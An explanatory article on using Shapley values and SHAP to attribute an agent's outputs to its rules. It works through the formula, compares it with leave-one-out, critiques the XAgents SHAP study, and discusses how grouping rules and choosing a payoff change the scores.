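# SHAP attributions over the rules of a language-model agent: what they explain and where they fail

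## Rules in language-model agents and how Shapley values divide credit

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model (a neural network trained to produce text) to carry out a task in steps. It reads a request, plans, calls tools or other agents, and returns an answer or an action. Many agents work partly from rules. A rule here is an explicit if-then statement or instruction that the agent receives or that routes its work, such as "if the question belongs to medicine, consult the medical expert agent". This example is a domain rule because it is tied to one field of knowledge.

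Someone who runs such an agent will eventually want to know which of its rules produced a given output. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a family of methods for answering such questions numerically. It is based on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing the gains of joint work among the participants. SHAP was first developed to score the inputs of ordinary predictive models, and *XAgents* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2024) applied it to the domain rules of a system of cooperating agents.

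### Where a rule can sit

A rule can act as a gate that decides where a task goes before the main work starts. XAgents rules have the form "IF x is of the k-th domain, THEN y = DEA(x)", where x is a subtask and DEA stands for a domain expert agent, a language model with a prompt for one field. A separate agent judges how strongly the subtask belongs to each domain (its membership degree), and another combines the experts' answers. A gate can also be ordinary code. Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, describe a university admissions dialogue in which executable rules choose each next question. Once the applicant has named a degree programme, the model asks about an English certificate. If the applicant hasn't named a programme after two attempts, the case goes to an admissions officer.

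Other rules are plain text in the prompt, which the model reads before it answers. Software developers, for example, keep instructions on how to build, test and format their code in project files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex load these files when a session starts. Putting a rule in the prompt does not force the model to follow it.

An agent can also retrieve rules from memory. In *Dual-Grained Agent Memory and Shapley Context Attribution for Multimodal Agentic Learner*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt training problems several times, reflect on its right and wrong attempts, and condense the lessons into IF-THEN rules for each type of problem. On a new problem, the agent retrieves rules from the closest categories and ranks them by a mix of similarity to the problem and past usefulness. The retrieved rules become ordinary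 prompt text. But the selection changes from problem to problem, so a rule may have had no effect only because it wasn't retrieved.

Finally, a rule can be written in code that checks or overrides the model's output. In another example from Handschuh and colleagues, a task allows an agent only two actions, looking up admission requirements and finishing. If the model proposes to send the applicant an offer, a rule blocks the action and returns the reason, and the model has to propose something else. *XAgents* (2025) describes a later version of the XAgents system, which adds a global rule that constrains the outputs of the domain rules and sends a subtask back for another attempt when a membership degree falls below a threshold.

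The same rule can often go in several of these places. For example, "Never approve a refund above 500 francs" can be a line in the prompt or a check in code, and the two versions leave very different evidence.

### Why the responsible rule is hard to find

A program can log whether a rule in its code fires, but when the rules are in a prompt, the model processes them together with the question, and the output doesn't show which ones affected it. Even a gate's log helps only partly once a language model merges what several experts wrote. The log may show that a medical and a legal expert both answered, even when everything in the merged text came from one of them.

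A rule's presence in the prompt also doesn't show that the model applied it. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) checked the instructions in context files such as AGENTS.md against 6,541 commits (saved code changes) that coding agents had made in 268 projects. The agents followed the instructions more often than not, but compliance split sharply between instructions they followed consistently and ones they essentially never followed.

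Long rulebooks make this worse. Handschuh and colleagues ran synthetic intake interviews of 4 to 96 questions. A model that applied the interview's rules by itself decided 39 of 60 cases correctly at 64 questions and 31 of 60 at 96, while a hybrid of the model and executable rules got all 770 of its runs right. Executable rules are not always more accurate, though. On 14 simulated callers to a telephone triage line, the model alone at first got 274 of 280 runs right, against 243 for the hybrid. The hybrid kept a record of its verdicts and reasons, which the researchers used to trace its errors to a single cause. After they corrected it in one place, the hybrid was right in 278 of 280 runs.

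Asking a model which rule it used may not give a reliable answer. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tested this with short notes in the system prompt, where an agent's rules usually go. The notes strongly influenced the model's answers. When a note stated a wrong answer, the model's accuracy was 0.05 before it was trained to report such influences better. After that training, it still acknowledged only 34 to 37% of the system-prompt notes that had influenced it. The same training did work for other kinds of outside information, so the weakness seems specific to the system prompt.

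The remaining option is to experiment by removing part of the prompt and running the model again. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives a small example. The prompt sets a puzzle about how fast people work, requires a unit conversion for the final answer, and adds an instruction to report a smaller number than the calculated one. In all five samples, the model ignores that last instruction and gives the correct answer, 1. Deleting the ignored instruction changes none of the five answers and deleting the unit conversion changes all five, as one would hope. But deleting the puzzle's figures changes only one answer, because without them the model makes a small generic guess, which is usually 1. The removal test measures only changes in the output, so it makes the figures look almost irrelevant even though the original calculation depended on them.

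Leave-one-out means removing one rule while keeping all the others. It can also miss a rule's effect when two rules can do the same job, because the remaining rule still does it. Running the agent with many different subsets of the rules can reveal this overlap, and the Shapley value combines the results into one number per rule.

### The formula and its axioms

The vocabulary comes from cooperative game theory. The players are the units that receive a score: here rules, in other work domains, tools or expert agents. A coalition is the subset of players left in place for one run of the agent. The payoff is a single number assigned to the output of that run, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, or the probability of a correct answer. Write $N$ for the set of all $n$ players, $C$ for a coalition and $v(C)$ for its payoff. The Shapley value of player $i$ is then

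$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the marginal effect of $i$, which is how much the payoff changes when $i$ joins the coalition $C$. The sum runs over every coalition without $i$, including the empty one.

The fraction in front is a weight. It equals the probability that exactly the members of $C$ arrive before $i$ when the players arrive one at a time in random order. Of the $n!$ possible orders, $|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!$ meet this condition, because the players before $i$ can be arranged in $|C|!$ ways and those after $i$ in $(n-|C|-1)!$ ways. The whole sum is therefore the average marginal effect of $i$ over all orders. These orders are used only for averaging and are unrelated to the order of the rules in the prompt.

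The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the formula in 1953. His paper, which Cambridge University Press put online as *A value for n-person games* (2009), derives it from axioms that "suffice to determine the value uniquely". Modern accounts usually list four:

- Efficiency: the players' scores add up to the total that the full set of players achieves, with nothing left over.
- Symmetry: if $v(C \cup \{i\}) = v(C \cup \{j\})$ for every coalition $C$ without $i$ and $j$, then $\phi_i(v) = \phi_j(v)$. Interchangeable players get equal scores.
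- Null player: if $v(C \cup \{i\}) = v(C)$ for every coalition $C$, then $\phi_i(v) = 0$. A player that never changes the payoff gets nothing.
- Linearity: $\phi_i(v+u) = \phi_i(v) + \phi_i(u)$. If a payoff is the sum of two payoffs, each player's score is the sum of its two scores.

Shapley used only three axioms because his efficiency axiom also covers null players. As the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* states it, this axiom applies to any group $T$ whose members alone determine the payoff, and it requires the scores within $T$ to add up to $v(T)$. Taking everyone as $T$ gives ordinary efficiency. If one player is null, the other players also form such a group, with the same total, so the null player's score must be zero.

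Efficiency needs a small adjustment for language models. In Shapley's games an empty coalition has a payoff of zero, but a model without any of its rules still answers, sometimes correctly. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025), which scores the parts of a prompt, therefore measures payoffs relative to that of the empty input, so the scores add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. This holds as long as the same coalition always returns the same payoff, which may not happen when a model's outputs are random.

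Shapley also assumed, as earlier game theory had, that the payoffs of a game's coalitions represent the game adequately. For an agent, this means that each set of rules is represented by one number. If that number depends only on whether the answer was correct, a rule that changes the tone of every answer but never its correctness is a null player.

### An example with three rules

Suppose an agent answers questions about medical negligence and has three rules. Rule M sends the question to a medical expert agent, rule L sends it to a legal expert agent, and rule S asks for short sentences. The payoff is the probability of a correct answer: 0.2 with neither M nor L, 0.7 with either of them, and 0.8 with both. S never changes it. Three players can arrive in six orders, with these marginal effects:

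| Order of arrival | Effect of M | Effect of L | Effect of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, L, S | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| M, S, L | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| S, M, L | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| L, M, S | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| L, S, M | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| S, L, M | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

Whichever expert rule arrives before the other raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.7, and the later one adds the remaining 0.1. The formula gives the same result without listing the orders. With three players the weight is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one and 1/3 for the coalition of two, so

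$$\phi_M = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.7-0.2) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.8-0.7) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.7-0.2) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.8-0.7) = 0.3,$$

where the two middle terms belong to the coalitions {L} and {S}. The scores add up to 0.6, which is the distance from 0.2 to 0.8.

Leave-one-out scores each rule with a single comparison, $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$. Removing either M or L lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.7, and removing S leaves it unchanged. The scores are therefore 0.1 for M, 0.1 for L and 0 for S. They add up to 0.2, so two thirds of the improvement from the rules is not credited to any rule.

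Both sets of numbers are calculated correctly. A developer who wants to know how much performance would drop without M should look at the 0.1. The mistake is to read that figure as M's share of the credit. If both experts together reached only 0.7, leave-one-out would give M and L zero each, and a developer who deleted both as useless would return the agent to 0.2. The Shapley value would give each 0.25. A drawback of the Shapley value is that no single run in the original example shows M's effect of 0.3, which is the average of 0.5 when L is absent and 0.1 when L is present.

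Leave-one-out can also assign too much credit. Naudot and colleagues describe a game with two features in which the payoff is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. Removing either feature reduces the payoff to 0, so leave-one-out gives each a score of 1, for a total of 2, while the Shapley value gives each feature 1/2.

Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, planted redundancy in a set of tests for attribution methods. The models under test return probabilities over fixed options instead of text. In 16 cases, the prompt contained a rule to classify a routine medical note as needing immediate care if the note contained either of two arbitrary code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt". The note contained both. The players were words, not rules, but they overlapped in the same way as M and L. Delaunay points out that leave-one-out misses this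 kind of redundancy. For example, if a triage note reports two warning signs that support the same conclusion, removing one may lower the model's probability only from 0.989 to 0.943.

How much this matters depends on how much the players overlap. If each player's effect is the same whichever others are present, leave-one-out and the Shapley value agree. *Agents that Matter* (2026) compared the two as ways of choosing which agent's prompt to improve in a multi-agent system. When one agent was chosen, task success was 48.0% with leave-one-out and 49.1% with the Shapley value, and leave-one-out used 79% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Perhaps the success rates were close because the agents in those systems mostly did separate jobs. The result is a fair argument for trying leave-one-out where nobody expects one player to make up for another's absence.

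### SHAP, and scores for one output or many

The Shapley value applies to any game with players and payoffs, and SHAP turns a model's prediction into such a game. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) made the model's input features the players and defined a coalition's payoff as the expected prediction when only those features are known. When no features are known, the payoff is the base value, which is the model's average prediction. SHAP values divide the difference between the actual prediction and the base value among the features.

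Lundberg and Lee also proved a uniqueness result. Among explanations that consist of a constant plus one term per feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions at once:

- Local accuracy: the constant and the terms add up to the prediction.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes more, or as much as before, whatever the other features are, its score does not fall.

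Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation, which is why SHAP is a family of procedures. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) lists several ways to approximate them, including weighted linear regression (KernelSHAP), sampling of feature combinations, and shortcuts for particular types of model.

Strictly speaking, an experiment that deletes rules from an agent and reruns it yields Shapley values of rules, while SHAP in its original sense concerns input features. XAgents is closer to the original sense because its players are the task's membership degrees, which it treats as input features.

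Shapley values are unique only for a given payoff and baseline, where the baseline is whatever stands in for an absent player. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method." If one team deletes a rule from the prompt and another replaces it with a neutral sentence, both can apply the formula correctly to the same agent and get different scores.

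A basic SHAP score is local, meaning that it explains one output for one input. A global score describes a rule's contribution across many outputs and is usually computed by averaging local scores, as *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* (2025) notes. Averaging is coherent because Shapley values are linear, so the average of a rule's scores on a hundred questions equals its Shapley value in a single game whose payoff is the average over those questions. Wang and colleagues similarly score each rule in their agent's memory on each training problem, with a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and accumulate the results into the measure of past usefulness that later guides retrieval.

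Averaging can also cancel out a rule's effects. A rule that raises the probability of a correct answer by 0.2 on half the questions and lowers it by 0.2 on the other half has a global score of zero, the same as a rule that has no effect on any question.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what determined the output, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) argues that confusing the two is dangerous, and that when legal consequences depend on an explanation, a plausible but unfaithful one "may be the worst-case scenario".

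Suppose the agent with rules M, L and S correctly answers a question about a drug dose, and an explanation credits M. Most people would find this plausible, but it is unfaithful if the merged answer ignored the medical expert and came from what the model had learned in training. A high score for S could be faithful if the demand for short sentences made the model drop an incorrect aside, even though the score would look like a bug.

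One cannot tell from the axioms which case applies, because they specify how to turn differences between payoffs into scores, and those differences can be misleading, as they were when the model guessed the answer to a puzzle whose figures were missing. Readers' approval does not settle the question either, because readers judge plausibility. Testing faithfulness requires cases where someone already knows the true cause, for instance because they planted it, as Delaunay did with the code words.

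## SHAP applied to domain membership in XAgents

XAgents is a natural first case because it writes out its rules and membership degrees, and its developers computed SHAP values from the degrees. The first *XAgents* paper appeared in November 2024. The second, which has a new subtitle, appeared in September 2025 and describes a version of the system with some parts changed.

### How a task passes through the system

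A planner agent first splits the task into subtasks and arranges them in a graph. Arrows show which subtasks need the results of others, and a final node combines their results into one answer.

For each subtask, a domain analyst agent writes the rules. It chooses from 20 domains, such as History or Biology, and labels the membership degree for each chosen domain on a six-step scale: Low, Lower, Mid-Low, Medium, Sub-High and High. The analyst is a language model and chooses each label without using a formula.

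Each rule then calls its own domain expert agent, which receives the subtask and the results of earlier subtasks and gives an answer. A fusion agent merges the answers. When they conflict, *XAgents* has it keep the answer with more votes, and then the answer whose rule has the higher membership degree. It isn't entirely clear which criterion takes priority when they disagree, for example when two experts with the label Medium outvote one with the label High. The order of the steps suggests that votes do, but a later passage treats votes and membership as two sources of confidence for the fusion agent to weigh. The fusion agent is a language model that receives these criteria in its prompt, so it may not apply them.

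In the 2025 version, the global rule then compares the merged answer with the goal of the whole task. If the resulting label is below Mid-Low, the analyst receives a description of what is missing and writes new rules. If several attempts fail, the system can drop the subtask or have the planner split it further.

### The Katharine Hepburn question

Both versions illustrate the process with the question of which film won Katharine Hepburn her second Oscar. The analyst wrote three rules, and the three experts disagreed:

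| Domain of the rule | Membership degree | Expert's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment and Media | High | *Guess Who's Coming to Dinner* (1967) |
| History | Medium | *The Lion in Winter* (1968) |
| Arts and Design | Medium | *Guess Who's Coming to Dinner* (1967) |

The fusion agent chose *Guess Who's Coming to Dinner*, which is correct (Hepburn won her third Oscar for *The Lion in Winter*). Two of the three experts gave this answer, including the one with the highest membership degree, so the example can't show whether the votes or the membership degrees determined the choice.

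In the 2025 version, these three rules are the analyst's third attempt. On the first, it chose Entertainment and Media (High), History (Medium) and Biology (Mid-Low). On the second, it kept Entertainment and Media at High but added Engineering at Medium and Arts and Design at High. On the third, it dropped Engineering, brought back History and lowered Arts and Design to Medium. The question about Hepburn was the same each time, although the analyst also had feedback from the global rule. Engineering is an odd choice for a question about an Oscar. The membership degree is therefore a judgement that can change between attempts, which matters for the SHAP study because it takes the degrees as given.

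### Accuracy with and without the rules

XAgents is more accurate than the systems its developers compared it with. Using GPT-4, it got 84.4% of trivia answers right in tasks of five questions and 88.1% in tasks of ten. GPT-4 answering in a single turn got 74.6% and 77.0%. On logic puzzles the scores were 75.0% for XAgents and 57.7% for the single turn, and on a word-guessing game they were 83.5% and 75.4%. The higher accuracy takes more tokens. On the word-guessing game, *XAgents* reports 6,010 tokens per task, against 515 for the single turn.

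The two versions report the same four scores for XAgents, although only the second describes a global rule and repeated attempts. The scores therefore can't show what these additions contribute.

The 2025 version also reports tests with whole components removed. Performance fell by 11% on average without the rule mechanism and by 16% without the task graph. This is decent evidence that the rule mechanism is useful. But the test removes the domain rules, the experts, the membership degrees and the global rule all at once, so it doesn't show whether an individual rule, such as the History rule, helps.

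### The SHAP study

The SHAP study, which the 2024 version describes in most detail, uses the trivia tasks, where the system writes a story on a given topic that must include the answers to a set of questions. A string match counts how many correct answers appear in the story. The researchers drew questions at random, with repetition, and grouped them into new tasks of 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 questions. They coded the membership degrees as numbers from 0.0 (Low) to 1.0 (High) in steps of 0.2.

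The result is a plot of 30,000 points on an axis from -1 to 1. Points with low membership have a SHAP value of 0.0, and points with high membership lie mostly between 0 and 1. The 2025 version moves the analysis to an appendix and describes the values as concentrated above 0.1 when membership is High and near 0.0 when it is Low. Both versions present this as proof of interpretability, described as "remarkable" in the first and "outstanding" in the second.

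The study is probably smaller than its 30,000 points make it look. If each point stands for one domain in one task, 30,000 points across 20 domains come from 1,500 tasks. If the five task sizes were also equally common, those tasks would contain 9,000 questions in total. The trivia benchmark has only 1,000 questions, according to the README for the *XAgents* code, so each would appear about nine times.

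The main text of neither version explains how a task with ten questions gets a single membership degree for History. The analyst could label the task as a whole, or the researchers could have taken the highest or average degree over the questions.

*XAgents* reports that the analyst's rules consistently have degrees between Medium and High, although the Biology rule in the Hepburn example is an exception. Most of the plot's Low points are therefore probably domains for which the analyst wrote no rule. If so, the plot mainly compares domains that had an expert with domains that had none.

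### What the SHAP values explain

The main text of both versions leaves out the payoff (the number that the SHAP values explain), the baseline and the model that produced the predictions. The README covers installation, data and usage but does not mention SHAP.

SHAP scores can differ considerably depending on the payoff, which is the number they explain. An axis from -1 to 1 suits any payoff between 0 and 1, because no marginal effect can then be larger than 1. Such a payoff could be the share of correct answers, the probability of a correct answer, or a plain 1 or 0 for right or wrong. If learning a membership degree raises a predicted probability from 0.60 to 0.90, the effect is 0.30 when the payoff is the probability. It is about 1.79 when the payoff is the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which many models use internally. It is 0 when the payoff is a yes-or-no decision with a threshold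 of 0.5, because the decision is yes both times. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) derives separate Shapley values for log-odds, probability and decision, all for the same small model. No choice is correct in general, and *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) calls the matter "more a practical than a mathematical question", but a reader needs to know which payoff the researchers chose.

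The baseline matters even more here. Suppose the researchers represented an unknown membership degree by 0.0, the code for Low, which would be reasonable because most domains are irrelevant to most questions. A domain whose actual degree is Low would then have the same value whether it is counted as known or unknown. The prediction would be the same either way, so the domain's SHAP value would be exactly zero for any predictor, even one that has learned nothing about the agent. Half of the reported pattern (zero for low membership) would therefore follow from the set-up alone.

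Another possibility is that the researchers fitted an ordinary predictive model to the membership degrees and the results, and explained that model instead of XAgents itself. Explaining the agent directly would mean running it many times with some of the membership degrees hidden. With 100 runs for each of 1,500 tasks, and the two minutes per task that *XAgents* measured on the word-guessing game, this would take about 200 days if done one run at a time. The SHAP values of a fitted model would describe the agent only to the extent that the model behaves like it.

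### A linear predictor produces the same pattern

A simple predictor helps show how much the shape of the plot reveals about the system behind it. Let the prediction be a constant plus a weighted sum of the membership degrees, $f(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$, and assume that the degrees are statistically independent. The SHAP values then have a short formula, which *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* proves as follows.

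In the expected prediction that SHAP uses as the payoff, known features enter with their actual values and unknown ones with their means:

$$v(C) = b + \sum_{i \in C} w_i x_i + \sum_{i \notin C} w_i E[x_i].$$

When feature $j$ joins the coalition, the term $w_j E[x_j]$ turns into $w_j x_j$ and everything else stays the same. The marginal effect of $j$ is therefore $w_j(x_j - E[x_j])$, whichever features were already known. The Shapley value is a weighted average of these identical effects, and the weights add up to 1, so

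$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - E[x_j]).$$

The SHAP value is the weight times the feature's value minus its mean, $w_j(x_j - E[x_j])$. Lundberg and Lee give the same formula, but they print the constant term of the explanation as $b$. It should be the base value, $b + \sum_j w_j E[x_j]$.

Suppose a domain has a weight of 0.4, and its membership degree is High (1.0) in 5% of tasks and Low (0.0) in the rest, so its mean is 0.05. The SHAP value is $0.4 \times (0 - 0.05) = -0.02$ when the degree is Low and $0.4 \times (1 - 0.05) = 0.38$ when it is High. On an axis from -1 to 1, a point at -0.02 is practically indistinguishable from zero. Multiplying the weight by the degree's deviation from its mean is therefore enough to produce the pattern that XAgents reports.

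The near-zero values depend on how rare the domain is, as one can see by changing how often it is High while keeping the weight at 0.4:

| Share of tasks where the domain is High | SHAP value when Low | SHAP value when High |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | -0.02 | 0.38 |
| 25% | -0.10 | 0.30 |
| 50% | -0.20 | 0.20 |

The gap between the two values is 0.4 in every row because it equals the weight. The rows differ only in where zero falls relative to the two values. With 20 domains and a few rules per subtask, most domains are rare in most tasks, so their Low points will be close to zero.

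According to the 2024 version, these points show that features with low membership have no effect on the prediction. In the linear example this would be wrong. If all 20 domains have a weight of 0.4 and each is High in 5% of tasks, the average task has one High domain. In a task with exactly one, that domain gets 0.38 and the other 19 get -0.02 each. Those 19 values look like nothing on the plot, but together they cancel the 0.38, so the total is zero, as it should be for an average task.

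The pattern needs only a positive weight and a rare feature. Many predictors have both, whatever the agent behind them does, so the pattern doesn't show that the researchers used a linear model. SHAP also doesn't test interpretability. Lundberg and Lee developed it for models that even experts struggle to understand, and it returns values for any of them, so a clear plot of SHAP values can come from an opaque system. The Hepburn table is a better argument for the interpretability of XAgents, because a reader can see which expert dissented and what it answered.

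### Where the association could come from

The High points in the plot lie mostly above zero, so tasks with a higher membership degree in a domain tend to get a higher prediction. If membership degrees were unrelated to the explained number, these points would scatter around zero. Assuming the explained number measures correctness, this is modest evidence that the analyst's labels are not random. The text describes only the two ends of the scale, so it's hard to say whether Medium falls in between.

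A positive association can arise in several ways, though, and only some of them involve the rules being useful. The least surprising is that the developers built it in by instructing the fusion agent to prefer answers from rules with high membership. A SHAP study that confirmed this effect would show that the fusion agent follows its instructions to some extent. That is worth checking, but it would not by itself explain why the system gives good answers.

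A more serious problem is that the same language model, GPT-4, wrote the labels and answered the questions in these experiments. A question about a famous film is easy to classify and easy to answer, while an obscure question may be hard to classify and hard to answer. Suppose that half of the questions are familiar to the model, and that it labels 90% of these High and answers 95% of them correctly. Of the obscure half, it labels 40% High and answers 50% correctly. Suppose also that within each half the label has no influence on the answer. The model then answers 81% of the questions labeled High correctly, and 56% of the others. A predictor that uses only the labels would give High a clearly positive weight, even though changing a label would change no answer.

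*Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's own documentation by Dillon, LaRiviere, Lundberg and colleagues, warns against assuming that the features most informative about a predicted outcome are also the ones to change to get a different outcome. In XAgents, a high SHAP value for a domain therefore does not show that raising its membership degree, or adding a rule for it, would improve the answers.

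Task size may also play a part, because tasks range from 2 to 10 questions and a longer task is more likely to include a question from any given domain. If each question has a 5% chance of belonging to History, and one History question is enough to label the task High, then History is High in about 10% of two-question tasks and 40% of ten-question tasks. With equal numbers of each size, the tasks where History is High have 7.2 questions on average, and the others have 5.6. Anything that improves with task size will therefore also seem to improve when History is High.

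All eight methods that *XAgents* compares score higher on the ten-question trivia tasks than on the five-question ones. This includes single-turn GPT-4, which has no domain rules, though it gains only 2.4 percentage points. Task size is therefore unlikely to account for SHAP values far above 0.1 if the number SHAP explains is the share of correct answers, but it could account for much more if that number is the count of correct answers, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Reporting the results separately for each size would have settled how much task size matters.

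Domains also tend to occur together, as "Entertainment and Media" and "Arts and Design" did for the Hepburn question, and this makes it harder to divide credit between them.

### Scoring a label and scoring a rule

Even with all of these problems solved, the study would have scored 20 membership degrees, not rules. A rule in XAgents consists of a membership degree, an expert, the expert's prompt and the expert's answer, and most of these never enter the calculation.

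In the Hepburn example, the domains History and "Arts and Design" both have the degree Medium, which the study codes as 0.6. One domain's rule supported the final answer and the other's contradicted it. A linear predictor with the same weight and mean for both domains would give them the same SHAP value. If the experts' answers were swapped, so that History named the right film and Arts and Design the wrong one, the SHAP values would not change for any predictor whose only inputs are the membership degrees, because those degrees would stay the same.

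The distinction remains when we explain the full agent instead of a fitted predictor. Suppose someone changes the label of the Entertainment and Media rule from High to Low but leaves its expert's answer in the merge. If the fusion agent applies its criteria in order, *Guess Who's Coming to Dinner* still wins by two votes to one, so the change has no effect. Removing the whole rule does affect the outcome, because each film then has one vote, both with the degree Medium, and neither criterion can decide between them.

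The label can also change the answer while every rule stays in place. If only the Entertainment and Media expert and the History expert had answered, the vote would be tied and the label would break the tie. Lowering it from High to Low would then select History's answer, which is the wrong film.

A developer deciding whether to keep the History rule needs to know the rule's effect, which they can measure only by running the agent without it. The closest experiment in XAgents removes the entire rule mechanism, but neither version of the paper reports removing one domain rule while keeping the others.

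## Removing rules and running the agent again

XAgents does not include an experiment that runs the agent on the same tasks with different subsets of its rules and computes each rule's Shapley value from the results. Every payoff would then come from the agent rather than from a fitted predictor.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *SkillShapley* for three skills, which are files of step-by-step instructions that an agent loads for one kind of task, such as filling in offer letters or repairing a factory schedule. They cut each file by hand into 9 to 11 blocks and ran every subset of the blocks, from 512 for the shortest file to 2,048 for the longest. Each subset ran on three tasks, and the payoff was the share of the three that the agent solved. Scoring all 30 blocks took 10,752 agent runs. In the scheduling skill, a block of code for deciding when to try a different machine scored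 0.1155, so it raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points on average. In the offer-letter skill, a sentence of background about spell-checking and Word's file format scored -0.0194.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that three choices define each of 26 existing explanation methods, including SHAP: how the method removes a feature, which behaviour of the model it measures, and how it summarises the results. Using the Shapley value settles only the third. With an agent's rules, someone also has to decide what counts as one rule. That choice hardly arises with a table of patient data, where each column is already a feature.

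### What counts as one player

A player can be as small as a word or as large as a whole file. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) describes an earlier test in which files such as AGENTS.md tended to make coding agents less successful and raised their running costs by more than 20%. A developer can use that result to decide whether to load such a file, but it doesn't show which part of the file caused these effects.

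Splitting the prompt into smaller players locates the effect more precisely, but it requires more runs and changes the scores. Suppose an agent gets a refund right only if its prompt contains three lines: a rule to convert the price into francs, the exchange rate, and a rule for rounding. If each line is a separate player, each scores 1/3. Combining the exchange rate and the rounding rule into one player raises the conversion rule's score to 1/2, although that rule's text and its effect on every run stay the same.

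In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, an early use of Shapley values on the parts of a prompt, Mohammadi (2024) measured how much grouping matters for real prompts. Mohammadi posted the paper in March 2024 and revised it with newer models in November 2026. The model must choose between two products, such as a $200 flight that takes five hours and a $350 flight that takes two. The flight prompt has 49 players: each price, each travel time, each remaining word, the line breaks and some punctuation. The payoff is the log-odds of answering "A" instead of "B".

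Mohammadi adds up the absolute values of all the scores and reports the share that belongs to the two prices and two travel times. For Qwen 3.8 27B, the median share over 16 flight questions was 19.1%. With the same model and questions, it rose to 40.8% when the players were ten longer phrases, such as "costs $200", and to 64.7% when the four values stayed separate and all the other words formed a single player. The share therefore means little without the list of players.

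A sensible default is the unit that someone would edit. *What Is a Skill Worth?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes each top-level list item a player and keeps its indented examples with it, because automatic optimisers edit skills in pieces of about that size. Another option is to start with larger units, as *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) does by scoring whole sentences and then splitting only the most interesting ones into phrases or words. For a rules file, this could mean scoring sections before single rules. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) treats four whole fields of a prompt as players, which leaves only 16 subsets to run.

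### What number the output gets

The payoff matters even more than the grouping, because it can reverse the sign of a score. Suppose a shop's agent has two rules. Rule D allows returns for 14 days. It is out of date, since the shop's website, which the agent can look up, now gives 30 days. Rule A tells the agent to apologise for any inconvenience. A customer asks for a refund 20 days after buying something. Here are the agent's replies under each subset, with invented similarity values:

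| Rules in the prompt | Reply | Similarity to the reply with both rules | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Approves the refund | 0.2 | 1 |
| A | Approves it and apologises | 0.3 | 1 |
| D | Refuses the refund | 0.9 | 0 |
| A and D | Refuses it and apologises | 1.0 | 0 |

Adding rule D raises similarity by 0.7 and lowers correctness by 1, whether or not rule A is present, so D's Shapley values are 0.7 for similarity and -1 for correctness. Rule A's are 0.1 and 0. Both sets of scores are right, because D is the main reason for the reply and also the reason it is wrong. But a developer who deleted the rule with the lower similarity score would remove the apology (A) and keep the outdated deadline (D).

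Similarity to the original answer is a popular payoff because it needs no answer key. *AgentSHAP* (2025), which scores an agent's tools instead of its rules, compares each response with the one the agent gives when it has all its tools. If the model's token probabilities are available, the payoff can instead be the probability of the original answer given a reduced prompt. This payoff would also give D a high score, because the refusal becomes more likely when D is present. Monteiro Paes and colleagues average the log probability over all tokens of the original answer, and they found that the resulting rankings clearly differed from those based on several measures of text similarity. Even two of these similarity measures agreed only partly, with a rank correlation of 0.75 on news summaries and 0.83 on question answering.

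In a user study, 88 machine-learning practitioners found explanations based on text similarity more faithful than those based on log probability. This result reflects how plausible the explanations seemed, since the participants could not see what had determined the summaries. Removal tests by the same researchers favoured log probability where it was available.

Correctness is a suitable payoff for a developer who wants to know whether a rule helps, but it has pitfalls. An experiment in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner, 2026) illustrates them. Two models received the sum "3+2=" after every combination of ten worked examples and at most one of seven short texts, mostly instructions, for a total of 8,192 prompts per model. The payoff was the probability that the next token was "5", divided by the same probability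 for the sum alone.

With GPT-OSS-20B, the instruction "Pretend you're a math expert" lowered this payoff by 3.057 on average. The bare sum had a probability of 0.22, so the drop in probability was about 0.67. The instruction "To do addition, subtract the two numbers" raised the payoff slightly. These figures are regression coefficients, but they correlated at 0.997 with the Shapley values the researchers computed for the same model.

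The payoff counts only the first token, so a reply that opens with a friendly sentence and then gives the right answer also has a low payoff. The instruction to pretend to be an expert may have mostly changed how the model starts its replies, and the low payoff doesn't establish that it made the model bad at arithmetic. A payoff that checked the whole reply would distinguish a wrong answer from a right one that comes later in the reply.

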